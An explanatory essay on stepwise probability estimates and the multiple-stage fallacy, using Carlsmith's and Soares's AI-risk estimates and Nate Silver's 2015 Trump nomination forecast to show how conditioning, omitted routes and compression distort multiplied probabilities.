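# The multiple-stage fallacy and stepwise estimates of AI catastrophe

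## How a probability is built from steps

A stepwise estimate is a probability calculated by listing the steps that lead to an outcome, giving each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying those probabilities. Engineers use the method for reactor accidents, and forecasters have used it for elections. Writers on AI risk use it to estimate the chance that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential through extinction or permanent loss of control.

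Careful people can start from the same list of steps and reach very different probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5% (Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*). Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, took a three-step version of the argument from Carlsmith's own appendix and got 77% (Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*). The two disagree about AI, but Soares also suspected the method. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, had already named the suspected error the multiple-stage fallacy, which means reaching a misleadingly small probability by multiplying estimates for many stages. Defenders of stepwise estimates answer that the label lets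 people dismiss a careful argument without showing which step is wrong. Judging between the two sides takes a little probability theory.

### The chain rule

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability that B is true assuming A is true.

Suppose a commuter keeps a record of 100 winter mornings. The plan each day is to ride a bus to the station, catch the 8:15 train and get off in the city on time, next door to the office. The bus ran on time on 80 mornings (call this A). On 72 of those 80, the commuter caught the train (B). On 63 of those 72, the train reached the city on schedule (C). So P(A) is 80/100, or 0.8; P(B|A) is 72/80, or 0.9; and P(C|A and B) is 63/72, or 0.875. Multiplying the three gives 0.63, which matches the 63 mornings in 100 on which the whole plan worked. The general form of this calculation is the chain rule:

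P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

It extends to any number of steps, each with a probability that assumes all the steps before it.

Assuming that the earlier steps came true makes a large difference to the result. If the commuter caught the train on 75 of all 100 mornings and the train arrived on schedule on 70, multiplying these frequencies would give 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.42, a third below the true figure. The true figure is higher because snow delays both buses and trains. A punctual bus is a sign that the roads and tracks are probably clear, even though it doesn't make the train punctual, and the conditional probability takes account of that evidence. To estimate a late step in a chain, one has to imagine having learned that the earlier steps came true, and ask what else would probably be true.

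Multiplying the unconditional probabilities of steps is correct only when the steps are independent, meaning that learning the outcome of one doesn't change the probabilities of the others. *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) omits this condition, describing the probability of two events together simply as P(A) times P(B). Its example is drawing a red queen from a pack of cards, where 1/2 × 1/13 gives the right answer of 1/26 because half of all queens are red, just as half of all cards are. Multiplying gives too low a number when events tend to occur together and too high a number when they tend to exclude each other. For example, a die roll can't be both even and odd, but multiplying the two probabilities would give a 1/4 chance of both.

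### Where an error can lie

The chain rule is a theorem that follows from the definition of conditional probability, P(B|A) = P(A and B) / P(A), where P(A) is above zero. Substituting this definition for each conditional probability in the product cancels every intermediate term, as the 80s and 72s cancel in 80/100 × 72/80 × 63/72, and leaves the probability that all the steps happen. So if a stepwise estimate is wrong but its arithmetic is right, the input probabilities are wrong or the list of steps does not match the outcome.

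If the inputs are correct, breaking the same event into more steps cannot lower the calculated probability. For example, the commuter's second step can be divided in two, so that on 76 of the 80 mornings the commuter reaches the platform in time and on 72 of those 76 there is room to board. The product is now 80/100 × 76/80 × 72/76 × 63/72, which is still 0.63. The new conditional probabilities are higher than the one they replace, which makes up for the extra factor. The order of the steps doesn't matter either, as long as each number is conditional on the steps already taken. If one person's estimate of the same event keeps shrinking as the list grows, at least one of the lists must contain a wrong number. The rule alone is not enough to tell which list is wrong, and it may be the short one, for instance because its author overlooked a difficulty that they noticed when writing the longer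 one.

The theorem also does not determine what the inputs should be. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) point out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that, outside random sampling, probability theory constrains how the probabilities of uncertain events relate to each other but does not determine their values. People with different knowledge or beliefs may assign different numbers to the same event without breaking any law of probability. Two people can therefore get 5% and 77% from the same three steps, even if both multiply correctly. Deciding which figure is closer to the truth requires arguments about AI, or about how well people estimate conditional probabilities.

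### Conjunctive and disjunctive cases

A case is conjunctive when the outcome requires several things to be true together, and disjunctive when any one of several things is enough. In a reply printed alongside Soares's comments, Carlsmith gives an extreme conjunctive example, the prediction that next New Year's Day lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. A house fire is much closer to disjunctive, since either faulty wiring or a dropped cigarette is enough to start one.

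An outcome becomes less likely as it requires more steps, and more likely as more routes lead to it. If a plan needs five independent things to go right, and each has a 90% chance, the plan succeeds about 59% of the time. If an accident can happen in five independent ways, and each has a 10% chance, the accident happens about 41% of the time, although no single route to it is likely. The two figures add up to 100% because the plan fails if any of its five parts fails, and each part has a 10% chance of failing.

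An outcome that requires several things to happen fails if any one of them doesn't. The commuter's plan failed on 37 of the 100 mornings: 20 when the bus was late, 8 when the bus was on time but the commuter missed the train, and 9 when the train itself was late. Subtracting those 37 mornings from 100 leaves 63, which matches the 63% found by multiplying the probabilities of the steps.

Outside textbook examples, it may be unclear which description fits, because a writer can often phrase the same argument either way: a catastrophe might need six things to go wrong, or survival might need several things to go right. Carlsmith accepts that listing many premises can bias an estimate, but warns that using very few, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how much has to be true for the conclusion to hold. In the exchange with Soares, Carlsmith treats the choice of steps as a matter of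 discriminating taste, where a good list shows as much conjunctive structure as the argument has and no more. This advice is sensible, but it doesn't include a way to check whether a list meets that standard, and two people with different pictures of the future will divide it up differently.

### What the product measures

The chain rule gives the probability that every step on the list happens. The probability of the outcome is a separate quantity, and how the two relate depends on whether the steps are sufficient for the outcome, necessary for it, or both. Write S for "all the listed steps happen" and O for the outcome. Then

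P(O) = P(S) × P(O|S) + P(not S) × P(O|not S)

The first term covers cases where the outcome happens through the listed steps. The second covers omitted routes, where the outcome happens even though at least one of those steps fails.

Suppose first that the steps are jointly sufficient, so that the outcome is certain once they have all happened. P(O|S) is then 1, and the product is a lower bound on the probability of the outcome. The steps in the commuter's list are jointly sufficient, but the commuter also arrived on time on 11 mornings when not all of them happened. On 2 of those mornings the bus was a few minutes late but the commuter still caught a punctual train, and on the other 9 a colleague drove the commuter in. The true chance of a punctual arrival was therefore 74%, 11 percentage points above the product of 63%.

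Carlsmith's list of six premises has the same structure. The last premise is that the permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI would constitute an existential catastrophe, so anyone who accepts all six accepts the outcome. Carlsmith says that not all six are necessary for that outcome, and therefore calls the product a lower bound. For example, one premise is that there will be strong incentives to build the relevant AI systems, but people might build them out of scientific curiosity even without such incentives.

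The true probability exceeds such a lower bound by the second term of the formula, which can be large when the product is small. If the listed steps have a 5% chance of all happening, a 10% chance of catastrophe in the other 95% of cases would add 9.5 percentage points and bring the total to 14.5%, almost three times the product. If the product is 77%, omitted routes could add at most 23 points. People who give low stepwise estimates therefore have more reason to look for omitted routes than people who give high ones.

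The probability also depends on how the outcome is defined. Carlsmith's figure covers only catastrophes that arise before 2070 because AI systems seek power in ways their makers did not intend. It excludes, among other things, cases in which AI gives the wrong people too much power. The product is still a lower bound on the total risk from AI, but a looser one. Following the philosopher Toby Ord, Carlsmith defines existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's long-term potential. Losing power does not meet that definition automatically, so Carlsmith makes it a separate, final premise that it would. A reader who expected AI systems to build an excellent future after taking over could accept the first five premises and reject the sixth.

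If instead each step is necessary, the outcome cannot happen when any step fails. P(O|not S) is then 0, and the product is an upper bound on the outcome's probability. Soares sketches an argument of this type, in which humanity needs three things to reach 2070 alive: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that attends to the problem competently. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares does not endorse, the product is 22.5%. Soares presents this as the implied chance of survival, but if the three requirements are only necessary, the chance is at most 22.5%, since humanity might meet them all and still perish from some other cause. Carlsmith objects that there is surely some chance of surviving with less than 20 years to prepare, so that requirement is not strictly necessary and the upper bound does not strictly hold.

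The product equals the probability of the outcome when the steps are each necessary and together sufficient. A combination lock with three wheels opens if and only if every wheel shows the right digit, so a random setting opens it with probability 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in a thousand. Forecasts about society rarely meet both conditions. When the steps are not all necessary and not together sufficient, the product is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the outcome's probability. It can still be close to that probability if the chance of reaching the outcome by omitted routes roughly offsets the chance that every step occurs without the outcome, but the forecaster would need a separate argument to show that it does.

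### The opposite error

Stepwise estimates became attractive partly because unaided judgement often overestimates the probability of detailed stories. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of rating a detailed story as likelier than one of its own parts. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of forecasters, most of them professional analysts, for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, even though the suspension occurs whenever both events do. The fallacy does not always appear. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction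 bias*, tested 1,032 people on two character sketches and found it with only one of the sketches.

A stepwise estimate guards against this mistake because no conditional probability exceeds 1, so adding a step can never raise the product. Long before anyone argued over Carlsmith's premises, Yudkowsky (2007) warned in *Conjunction Fallacy* that extra detail can make an event seem more plausible while making it less probable. He invited readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions.

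## Nate Silver's six-stage forecast of Donald Trump's nomination

Yudkowsky named the multiple-stage fallacy in March 2016, while commenting on an election forecast that was going badly wrong. Nate Silver, founder and editor of the data-journalism site FiveThirtyEight, had published the forecast in August 2015 as "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Silver gave Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president, although Trump led the polls in a field of about 17 candidates.

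### Six stages at 50% each

The stages followed the calendar of a nomination contest: free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire (the first two states to vote), winnowing, delegate accumulation and endgame. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky helped found, Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each stage. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1/64, or about 1.6%, which rounds to 2%.

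*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) restates the stages as tasks that any candidate faces. The table lists each task with the chance of nomination that Silver's numbers imply for a candidate who has just completed it. The chance doubles with each completed task, because one factor of a half drops out of the product.

| Stage | Task | Implied chance of nomination after passing |
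|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | Gain and keep attention | 3% |
| Heightened scrutiny | Withstand scrutiny | 6% |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | Succeed in the early states | 12.5% |
| Winnowing | Build an organisation | 25% |
| Delegate accumulation | Collect delegates to the party convention | 50% |
| Endgame | Get a majority at the convention | 100% |

These numbers rested on a theory of how parties choose candidates. Darrow (2016), in *Donald Trump's Success Stumps Analytics Whiz Nate Silver*, reports three assumptions that guided FiveThirtyEight's early thinking: that Trump's poll numbers seemed to reflect heavy television coverage, that he looked like a factional candidate who would stall at 20% to 30% of the vote, and that the Republican establishment would stop him early. The last assumption matched the thesis of *The Party Decides*, a political science book Silver relied on, that party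 insiders largely settle who gets the nomination.

Other commentators were at least as dismissive. An analyst at the Cook Political Report put Trump's chance at "approximately zero percent" that summer. The Intercept (2016) lists FiveThirtyEight's own figures for August as 0%, 2% and minus 10%, the last presumably a joke.

### From the first forecast to the nomination

Silver raised the estimate as Trump's lead lasted. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes Silver's list: 2% in August, 5% in September, 6% in November, about 7% in early December and 12% to 13% in early January. Nobody had voted by then, so Trump had passed at most two of the six stages. With the August method's 50% chance at each of the remaining four, the estimate would have been at most 6.25%, half the January figure. Reaching 12.5% would require a chance of about 59% at each of the four stages. Silver had moved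 away from the August numbers before the first vote, though in December he was still writing that Trump's hardest hurdles lay ahead (Salon, 2016).

Bettors moved faster, making Trump the favourite for the nomination on the Betfair exchange on 13 January, according to SBC News (2016). He came second in Iowa, won New Hampshire, and by 12 March had 459 delegates to Ted Cruz's 352, with 1,237 needed for a majority. Silver told a conference that day that there was still "a fairly good chance" of Trump falling short of a majority before the convention. If the first ballot produces no winner, in what journalists call a contested or brokered convention, most delegates become free to vote for somebody else. Silver pointed out that many of them were not Trump fans.

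Yudkowsky counted Trump as having passed four of the six stages by this point. Silver's method implied a 25% chance of the nomination, from 0.5 × 0.5 for the two remaining stages. Prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, put the chance at 74% according to Yudkowsky and 75% according to Arbital, which dates the figure to late March.

Trump's market prices then fell sharply. *Trump's probability of winning nomination drops* (Athavaley, 2016) reported that his price on PredictIt was 44% on 1 April, down from 67% a week earlier. Political Wire (2016) quotes figures from Silver showing a fall from about 70% to 56% on Betfair. His Betfair price then dropped to 47% just before the Wisconsin primary, a price that the National Constitution Center described as his lowest in about two months. Cruz won Wisconsin, but Trump won Indiana on 3 May and became the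 presumptive nominee, as On the Media's *FiveThirtyEight vs. the Data Detractors* (2016) recounts. His last two rivals left the race, and the convention fight anticipated in the sixth stage did not take place.

### The post-mortem and Sam Wang's criticism

The day after the Indiana primary, Silver conceded that FiveThirtyEight had "basically got the Republican race wrong". On 18 May he published a fuller account, "How I Acted Like A Pundit And Screwed Up On Donald Trump". His main admission was that the early forecasts were not based on a statistical model. FiveThirtyEight had translated "subjective odds" into percentages. Morris (2016) writes in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that this gave a false impression of precision.

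Silver had no model because he had too little data. The modern primary system dates from 1972, and in a March interview with WNYC Studios he counted between 10 and 15 contests since then. An event that has never happened in 12 tries may still be fairly likely, whereas sports forecasters can often look back over a thousand games.

Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that Silver, in his post-mortem, thought the early forecasts were overconfident but warned that a single event is a poor test of a probability and that hindsight could lead forecasters to overcorrect. During the previous campaign, he had scolded experts for writing off another outsider, Herman Cain, who dropped out a month later. Silver felt he had "over-learned" that lesson by the time Trump ran. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, quotes his revised view that 2% or 5% had been too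 low but 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate.

None of the five headline points in Silver's post-mortem concerns multiplying the stages' probabilities. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam complained that Silver had blamed political factors and the difficulty of the problem without explaining what was wrong with the calculation.

Sam Wang, a Princeton neuroscientist who runs the poll-based Princeton Election Consortium, had been making a different complaint since before the voting began. In *Thoughts on Faulty Priors* (22 January 2016), he argued that analysts committed to *The Party Decides* found it hard to accept what the polls showed. He thought Trump would probably win the nomination, and wrote that the six-stages essay now sounded like "non-data" punditry. Wang was harsher in May, when he wrote in *Did data journalism lose* (2016) that the slow retreat from 2% was an apparent case of motivated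 reasoning, in which people reject evidence because they dislike where it leads.

Wang agreed with much of the post-mortem, including Silver's admission about the missing model. But Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, objected to Silver saying in hindsight that the right starting estimate was 10% to 12%. Wang wrote that such a number rests on taste, and that quoting it after the event gives an appearance of rigour without the substance. The number was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible, and Wang doubted that Silver would have revised anything if Trump had lost.

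### Whether 2% was too low in August

The arithmetic behind the revised figure supports Wang's argument. According to a reader's comment under his post, Silver took six or eight earlier candidates who resembled Trump, all of whom had lost, and combined that record with a starting assumption that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely, which averages 50%. By the standard formula, six straight failures reduce that average to a quarter of its starting value, or 12.5%, and eight reduce it to a fifth, or 10%. The same reader suggested that Silver could equally have started from 1 in 16, roughly an equal share for each candidate. If that starting point carries the same weight as the first, the same failures reduce it to 1.6% or 1.3%, close to the August forecast. The record of past losers can therefore support either forecast, depending on the starting assumption.

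Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam argue that 2% could not have been right. They reason that every candidate faced similar hurdles, so the same method would give each of them 2%, yet the chances must add up to nearly 100% because somebody has to win. This would be a serious inconsistency if Silver had given every candidate 50% at every stage, but his forecast was only about Trump. A rival with an 80% chance at each of six stages would have had a 26% chance overall, and a few such rivals would have left little for everyone else. Their argument does show that Silver put Trump, who led the polls, well below the average chance for 17 candidates, which is about 6%, and that he needed strong reasons to do so.

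Trump's victory is some evidence against the forecast. It was six times as probable on an estimate of 12% as on one of 2%, so someone who had thought the two estimates equally credible should afterwards favour the higher one by six to one. But events with a 2% chance happen once in 50 times, and people remember this forecast because it failed. Even Wang allowed that in July 2015 Trump's popularity might have been short-lived. The 2% estimate was probably too low, as Silver came to think, but it was not absurd in August.

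Silver's low number also probably did not come from the stages. The Cook analyst reached "approximately zero" without multiplying anything, and so did the many columnists who announced that Trump would never be the nominee. They and Silver shared a belief about Republican voters and party leaders. A forecaster who already holds that belief may choose 50% per stage because the product looks about right.

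### The implied 25% in March

Yudkowsky's case rests on a later point in the contest, and he conceded that a low initial probability "might not have been crazy". Silver's August forecast also implied that if Trump passed the first four stages, he would have about a 25% chance of passing the other two. Trump did pass the first four, and in March well-informed people put his chance of passing the rest at close to 75%.

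The size of the gap depends on the date, since PredictIt had Trump at 44% about a week later. The comparison is also inexact, because Silver's 25% assumed only that Trump had passed four stages, while traders in March also knew how he had passed them, how many delegates he held and which rivals remained. Some ways of passing would have left him much weaker. If 25% was the right average over all of them, at most a third, weighted by probability, could have left him with a 75% chance. If his real chance was nearer 44%, that limit rises to 57%, which is much easier to believe.

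Silver's stages for "delegate accumulation" and the endgame together deserved more than the 25% he gave them. TradeArabia's *Trump's nomination chances drop* (2016) reports that PredictIt's price for a brokered convention rose from 43% to 69% over the week in which Trump's own price fell from 67% to 44%. At the start of that week, then, traders saw a 57% chance that somebody would win on the first ballot, and that somebody was almost certainly Trump. The other 10 points of his 67% came from the chance that he would win a brokered convention. If passing "delegate accumulation" meant securing a majority, Silver's 50% for that stage was close to the market's 57%, but his 50% for the endgame was too low, because a candidate who arrives with a majority of the delegates has nearly won. If passing meant only finishing with the most delegates, 50% was far too low for a candidate with Trump's lead.

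Silver thought the traders overrated Trump's chances at a contested convention, one that went past the first ballot. On 1 April, Betfair's prices were 56% for Trump and 63% for a contested convention, which implied that he would win about 30% of such conventions. Silver wrote that these prices didn't make much sense. Giving Trump no chance after the first ballot would have lowered his total to 37%, still above 25%. But before the Wisconsin primary, Betfair's price for a contested convention reached 80%, and the same assumption would have left him with 20%. The 25% estimate was too low for March, probably by a wide margin, but a reasonable person could have defended it for a few days in April.

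### From one forecast to a named fallacy

Yudkowsky published the criticism on Facebook, and it was reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had been warning against the pattern for some time as the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy", but renamed it after a reader pointed out a problem with that label. The old name reflected his worry that someone who has learned to beware of the conjunction fallacy can divide any event into stages and invoke the fallacy to make the event look very improbable.

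Yudkowsky suspected that Silver's mistake was a failure of imagination. Silver certainly knew that later probabilities must be conditional on earlier ones. But when he pictured Trump collecting delegates in the spring, he was probably picturing the weak candidate of August 2015 instead of one who had already survived four tests that Silver expected to be hard. Yudkowsky also said that people in general are reluctant to give any stage a high enough probability and that they neglect routes to the outcome that the stages omit, though he did not think omitted routes had played a critical role in this forecast.

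Yudkowsky split the market's 74% into roughly 90% for winning enough delegates and 80% for then winning the convention, to show how high stage probabilities sometimes need to be. He wrote that such figures would have sounded overconfident without a market price to support them. The point is fair, but he guessed the split, and PredictIt's prices later that month suggest a lower probability for the delegates and a higher one for the convention.

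Yudkowsky was writing after the forecast had clearly failed, and he acknowledged that he was too late to register a disagreement in advance. The forecast was also a weak example of the method, with the same round number at every stage and no model behind it. He still concluded that nobody should reason this way at all, and cited an estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) as a worse example. One reader of the reposted text replied that the new name was confusing because it could mean that breaking an event into stages is itself a fallacy, or only that people who do so tend to make particular mistakes.

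## Three ways a stepwise estimate can come out too low

Yudkowsky had three particular mistakes in mind. A forecaster may fail to make the later probabilities conditional on the earlier steps, may overlook routes to the outcome that skip a listed step, or may give every step a probability too close to 50%. A forecaster can make any of these mistakes without the others. Simple arithmetic shows how large an error each can cause, and that two of them sometimes make an estimate too high.

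### Too little conditioning

Multiplying the steps' separate probabilities gives too low a figure when the steps have a shared cause, an underlying fact that makes several of them more likely together. For example, if snow delays both a commuter's bus and her train, multiplying how often each is late underestimates how often both are late on the same day.

Suppose a candidate must pass six stages to win a nomination. The candidate is either strong or weak, and nobody can yet tell which. There is a 10% chance that the candidate is strong and passes each stage with probability 95%, and a 90% chance that the candidate is weak and passes each with probability 40%. The chance of passing the first stage is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.455. Every later stage, considered on its own, has the same 45.5% chance, so a forecaster who ignores conditioning raises 0.455 to the sixth power and gets 0.9%. The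 true chance is

0.1 × 0.95⁶ + 0.9 × 0.4⁶ = 0.0735 + 0.0037 = 0.077

or 7.7%, more than eight times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the case in which the candidate is strong. The table shows how each pass should change the forecaster's mind.

| Stage | Chance that the candidate is strong, given the earlier passes | Chance of passing this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45.5% |
| 2 | 21% | 51% |
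| 3 | 39% | 61% |
| 4 | 60% | 73% |
| 5 | 78% | 83% |
| 6 | 89% | 89% |

A candidate who has passed four stages has a 74% chance of passing the last two, but multiplying 45.5% by itself gives 21%. The gap between 74% and 21% is similar to the gap between the market price in March 2016 and the 25% implied by Silver's forecast.

Winning an early stage is evidence that a candidate was already strong. Suppose that strong candidates always pass, weak ones never do, and a candidate has a 10% chance of being strong. Each stage then has a 10% chance on its own, and so do all six together, but multiplying the six probabilities gives one in a million. If six stages each have a 45.5% chance on their own, the overall chance can be anywhere from zero to 45.5%, depending on how the stages are related.

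Soares applies similar reasoning to the list of stages itself in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* If the future passes through the first stage or two that somebody named in advance, the process used to choose the stages probably has some merit, and the forecaster should be more confident about the rest. Carlsmith agreed and suggested making the shared cause a premise of its own. If Trump's chances depend on his skill as a campaigner, a forecaster should estimate how likely he is to be a very good campaigner, and also allow for his winning without being one. In the invented model, the forecaster would estimate the 10% chance that the candidate is strong, the 74% chance that a strong candidate passes every stage, and the 0.4% chance that a weak one does. Together, these give the right answer of 7.7%. The remedy depends on identifying the shared cause beforehand,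 which is hard when the cause is that the forecaster's own theory is wrong.

### Why imagining a surprise moves people less than seeing it

A forecaster who knows all this can still condition too little. Yudkowsky suspected that people who imagine Trump winning four stages change their minds less than people who watch it happen, and wondered whether this was "some sort of reverse hindsight bias".

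Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012), in *Updating*, tested this difference on Princeton undergraduates, using Bill Clinton's results in the 1992 presidential election. Twenty students watched an experimenter look up whether Clinton had won or lost a swing state, then estimated the chance of the same result in a second state. Another 20 only supposed the result in the first state, and a control group of 20 heard nothing about a first state. The average estimates were 64% after learning, 53% after supposing and 51% in the control group. Supposing had almost no effect, although the two states had gone the same way in 60% of the pairs. By the experiment's measure of accuracy, the students who supposed did about as well as someone answering 50% every time.

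Zhao and colleagues suggest a "deficit of imagination" as the explanation. They ask the reader to suppose that lions are roaming the neighbourhood, and then to judge how likely various other events would be. Few people could do this well, because so many of their beliefs would have to change at once. However, the groups were small, and the results were less consistent in two further experiments with decks of cards. Supposing made people less accurate in both, but in one it moved their answers away from 50% instead of towards it.

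A larger experiment shows the direction of the error more clearly. In *Contingent Belief Updating*, Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024) showed 450 people two bags containing known mixtures of blue and orange balls. A computer chose a bag at random and drew a ball from it. Some participants saw the ball's colour before estimating which bag it came from, while others said what they would believe if the ball were a particular colour, such as blue. Those who saw the colour missed the correct probability by 7.2 percentage points on average, and those who imagined it missed by about 4 points more. Both groups reacted too little to the evidence, but those who imagined the colour reacted even less, and their extra error grew with the strength of the evidence. A third group considered both colours in advance, and its error was 2.4 points larger than that of the people who saw the ball. Of 38 economists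 surveyed beforehand, only one had expected that group to do worse.

Aina and colleagues also measured how far people under-react. A perfect reasoner multiplies the odds of one bag against the other by the strength of the evidence, which is how many times as likely the observed colour is from the first bag as from the second. Participants behaved as if they had first raised the strength of the evidence to the power of 0.76 when they saw the ball, and 0.63 when they imagined it. In the candidate model, a strong candidate is 2.375 times as likely as a weak one to pass a stage. A forecaster who raised that figure to the power of 0.63 at every stage would give the candidate a 3.6% chance of the nomination, less than half the true 7.7%. After the candidate had passed four stages, the same forecaster would give a 50% chance of passing both of the last two. Applying a result about one coloured ball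 to six political contests is a long extrapolation, but it suggests that a forecaster can condition at every step and still end up with an estimate that is far too low.

Real events also bring details that a bare supposition lacks. When a candidate wins a primary, observers learn who voted for them and how the rivals responded. Someone who only supposes the win has to invent an explanation for it, and may not try. A reader of Yudkowsky's post made this point about Jeff Kaufman's cryonics estimate, which the post attacked. Kaufman's numbers implied about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, the reader argued, there would probably be a reason for it, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry. Most of the later obstacles would then look smaller, especially the risk that nobody ever develops the technology to extract the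 information from a frozen brain. Kaufman's list had around 30 probabilities, far too many to look for such an explanation at each step.

In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman pointed out that every number in the estimate was already conditional on the earlier steps going right, as a footnote had explained. For instance, he thought it fairly unlikely that running a simulation of his brain would cost too much, because a world that had reached that step would very probably have cheap, powerful computers. But he conceded that it is "really hard" to reason as though one had seen several surprising things happen, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

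### Omitted routes

A list can also be wrong because it includes a step that the outcome doesn't need. How much probability the product then misses depends on that step's own probability. Write p for the probability of the unnecessary step, r for the probability that everything else on the list happens if this step does, and s for the probability that the outcome happens if this step fails. If completing the whole list guarantees the outcome, and the rest of the list is required whenever this step happens, then

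P(outcome) = p × r + (1 − p) × s

Suppose a step has probability p, and catastrophe has probability r if the step happens and s if it doesn't. The stepwise estimate includes p × r but omits (1 − p) × s. If the step makes no difference, s equals r and the true probability is r, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 1/p. An irrelevant step with a 50% chance halves the estimate, and two of them cut it to a quarter, whereas one with a 90% chance reduces it by a tenth. Often a step makes catastrophe more likely without being essential. If p is 50%, r is 40% and s is 10%, the estimate is 20% and the true probability is 25%. Someone checking a list for omitted routes should therefore start with the least probable steps and ask what would happen if each of them failed.

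The same mistake can sometimes be described either as an omitted route or as a probability that was too low. Arbital gives the last stage of Silver's forecast as an example of an omitted route, because Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight. One could equally call that stage necessary and say that Silver's 50% for it was too low.

Routes outside the list matter only if they lead to the outcome being estimated. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog multiplied the probabilities of five stages to get a 2.6% chance of extinction or permanent loss of control from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. The reply *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* lists other routes to disaster, including people using an obedient AI to do something horrific. The blogger had separately given that route an 8% chance, about three times the product of the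 five stages. An estimate of the danger from misalignment can correctly exclude it, but anyone who took 2.6% for the total danger from AI would leave out most of the danger the blogger estimated.

Sometimes the alternatives are negligible. Kaufman left them out of the cryonics estimate on purpose, because he saw one main path from freezing to revival. He gave reviving the body directly, instead of scanning the brain and simulating it, less than a 0.1% chance because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are so toxic.

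Adding routes to a list can also make an estimate too high. The forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how someone can commit the reverse of Yudkowsky's fallacy by listing many separate routes to an outcome, slightly overestimating the probability of each and adding them up. For example, if ten mutually exclusive routes each have a true chance of 2%, the total is 20%, but a person who puts each at 5% gets 50%. According to the post, people seldom write out such sums and more often just say that the case for something is disjunctive, which leaves the overestimate implicit.

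### Compression

Compression is the tendency to report probabilities closer to the middle of the scale than the evidence warrants. It can make the product of many high probabilities much too low. If six steps each have a true conditional probability of 95%, the chance that all of them happen is 74%. Someone who reports 80% for each step gets 26%. Each answer is 15 percentage points too low, but the product is 47 points too low. In general, if n steps each have a true probability p and a forecaster reports q for each, the forecaster's product is (q/p)ⁿ times the true one.

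With enough steps, tiny errors in each one compound into a large error. *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* imagines someone estimating humanity's chance of surviving superintelligent AI for a hundred years, one year at a time. For a distant year such as 2093, a 99% chance of survival may seem reasonable. But 0.99 to the hundredth power is about 0.37, which implies a 63% chance of extinction. If the right yearly figure were 99.9%, the chance of extinction would be about 10%. The two yearly figures differ by less than one percentage point, and few people could explain why they preferred one to the other.

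Soares describes what compression does when people are unsure about every step. Someone who answers "about 50%" each time gets 1/2ⁿ for n steps, which is 12.5% for three steps, 1.6% for six and 0.1% for ten. The result depends only on the number of steps, so it would be the same for a nomination, a reactor accident or the end of the world. Answers scattered evenly around 50% make the product even lower. For example, 0.3 × 0.7 is 0.21, while 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25.

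Yudkowsky considered this mistake especially dangerous for people who have read about overconfidence, because they have learned to distrust anyone who claims to be 90% sure. Some readers objected that overconfidence is the more common fault. Another replied that the two complaints are compatible, because underconfidence about the parts can produce overconfidence about the whole. Someone who gives each of six steps a 50% chance sounds modest, but is committed to odds of 63 to 1 against the outcome. Psychologists have studied in the laboratory how strongly people compress their estimates.

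Compression doesn't always make the product too low, because it raises low probabilities as well as lowering high ones. If six steps each have a true probability of 10% and a forecaster reports 25% for each, the product is about 1 in 4,000 when it should be 1 in a million. In a mixed list, one unlikely step can outweigh several likely ones. Reporting 25% for one 10% step multiplies the estimate by 2.5, and the estimate still comes out too high unless the forecaster also reports 80% for at least six 95% steps. To show that compression has made an estimate too low, a critic therefore has to argue that the steps really are likely, which requires evidence about the subject of the forecast.

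### The temptation to add stages

Dividing a step into smaller ones leaves the product unchanged if the probabilities are right, but not if the forecaster compresses them towards 50%. Suppose a forecaster moves every probability a third of the way towards 50%, so that 95% becomes 80%. The table shows this forecaster's estimates for an event with a true probability of 74%, when it is split into different numbers of equally likely steps.

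| Number of steps | True probability of each step | Reported probability of each step | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 66% | 66% |
| 2 | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 3 | 90% | 77% | 45% |
| 6 | 95% | 80% | 26% |
| 12 | 97% | 82% | 9% |

Yudkowsky warned that a sceptic who wants the estimate to be low will be tempted to list more stages. The table shows why choosing the stages would be enough to lower the estimate, even if the audience supplied its own probabilities.

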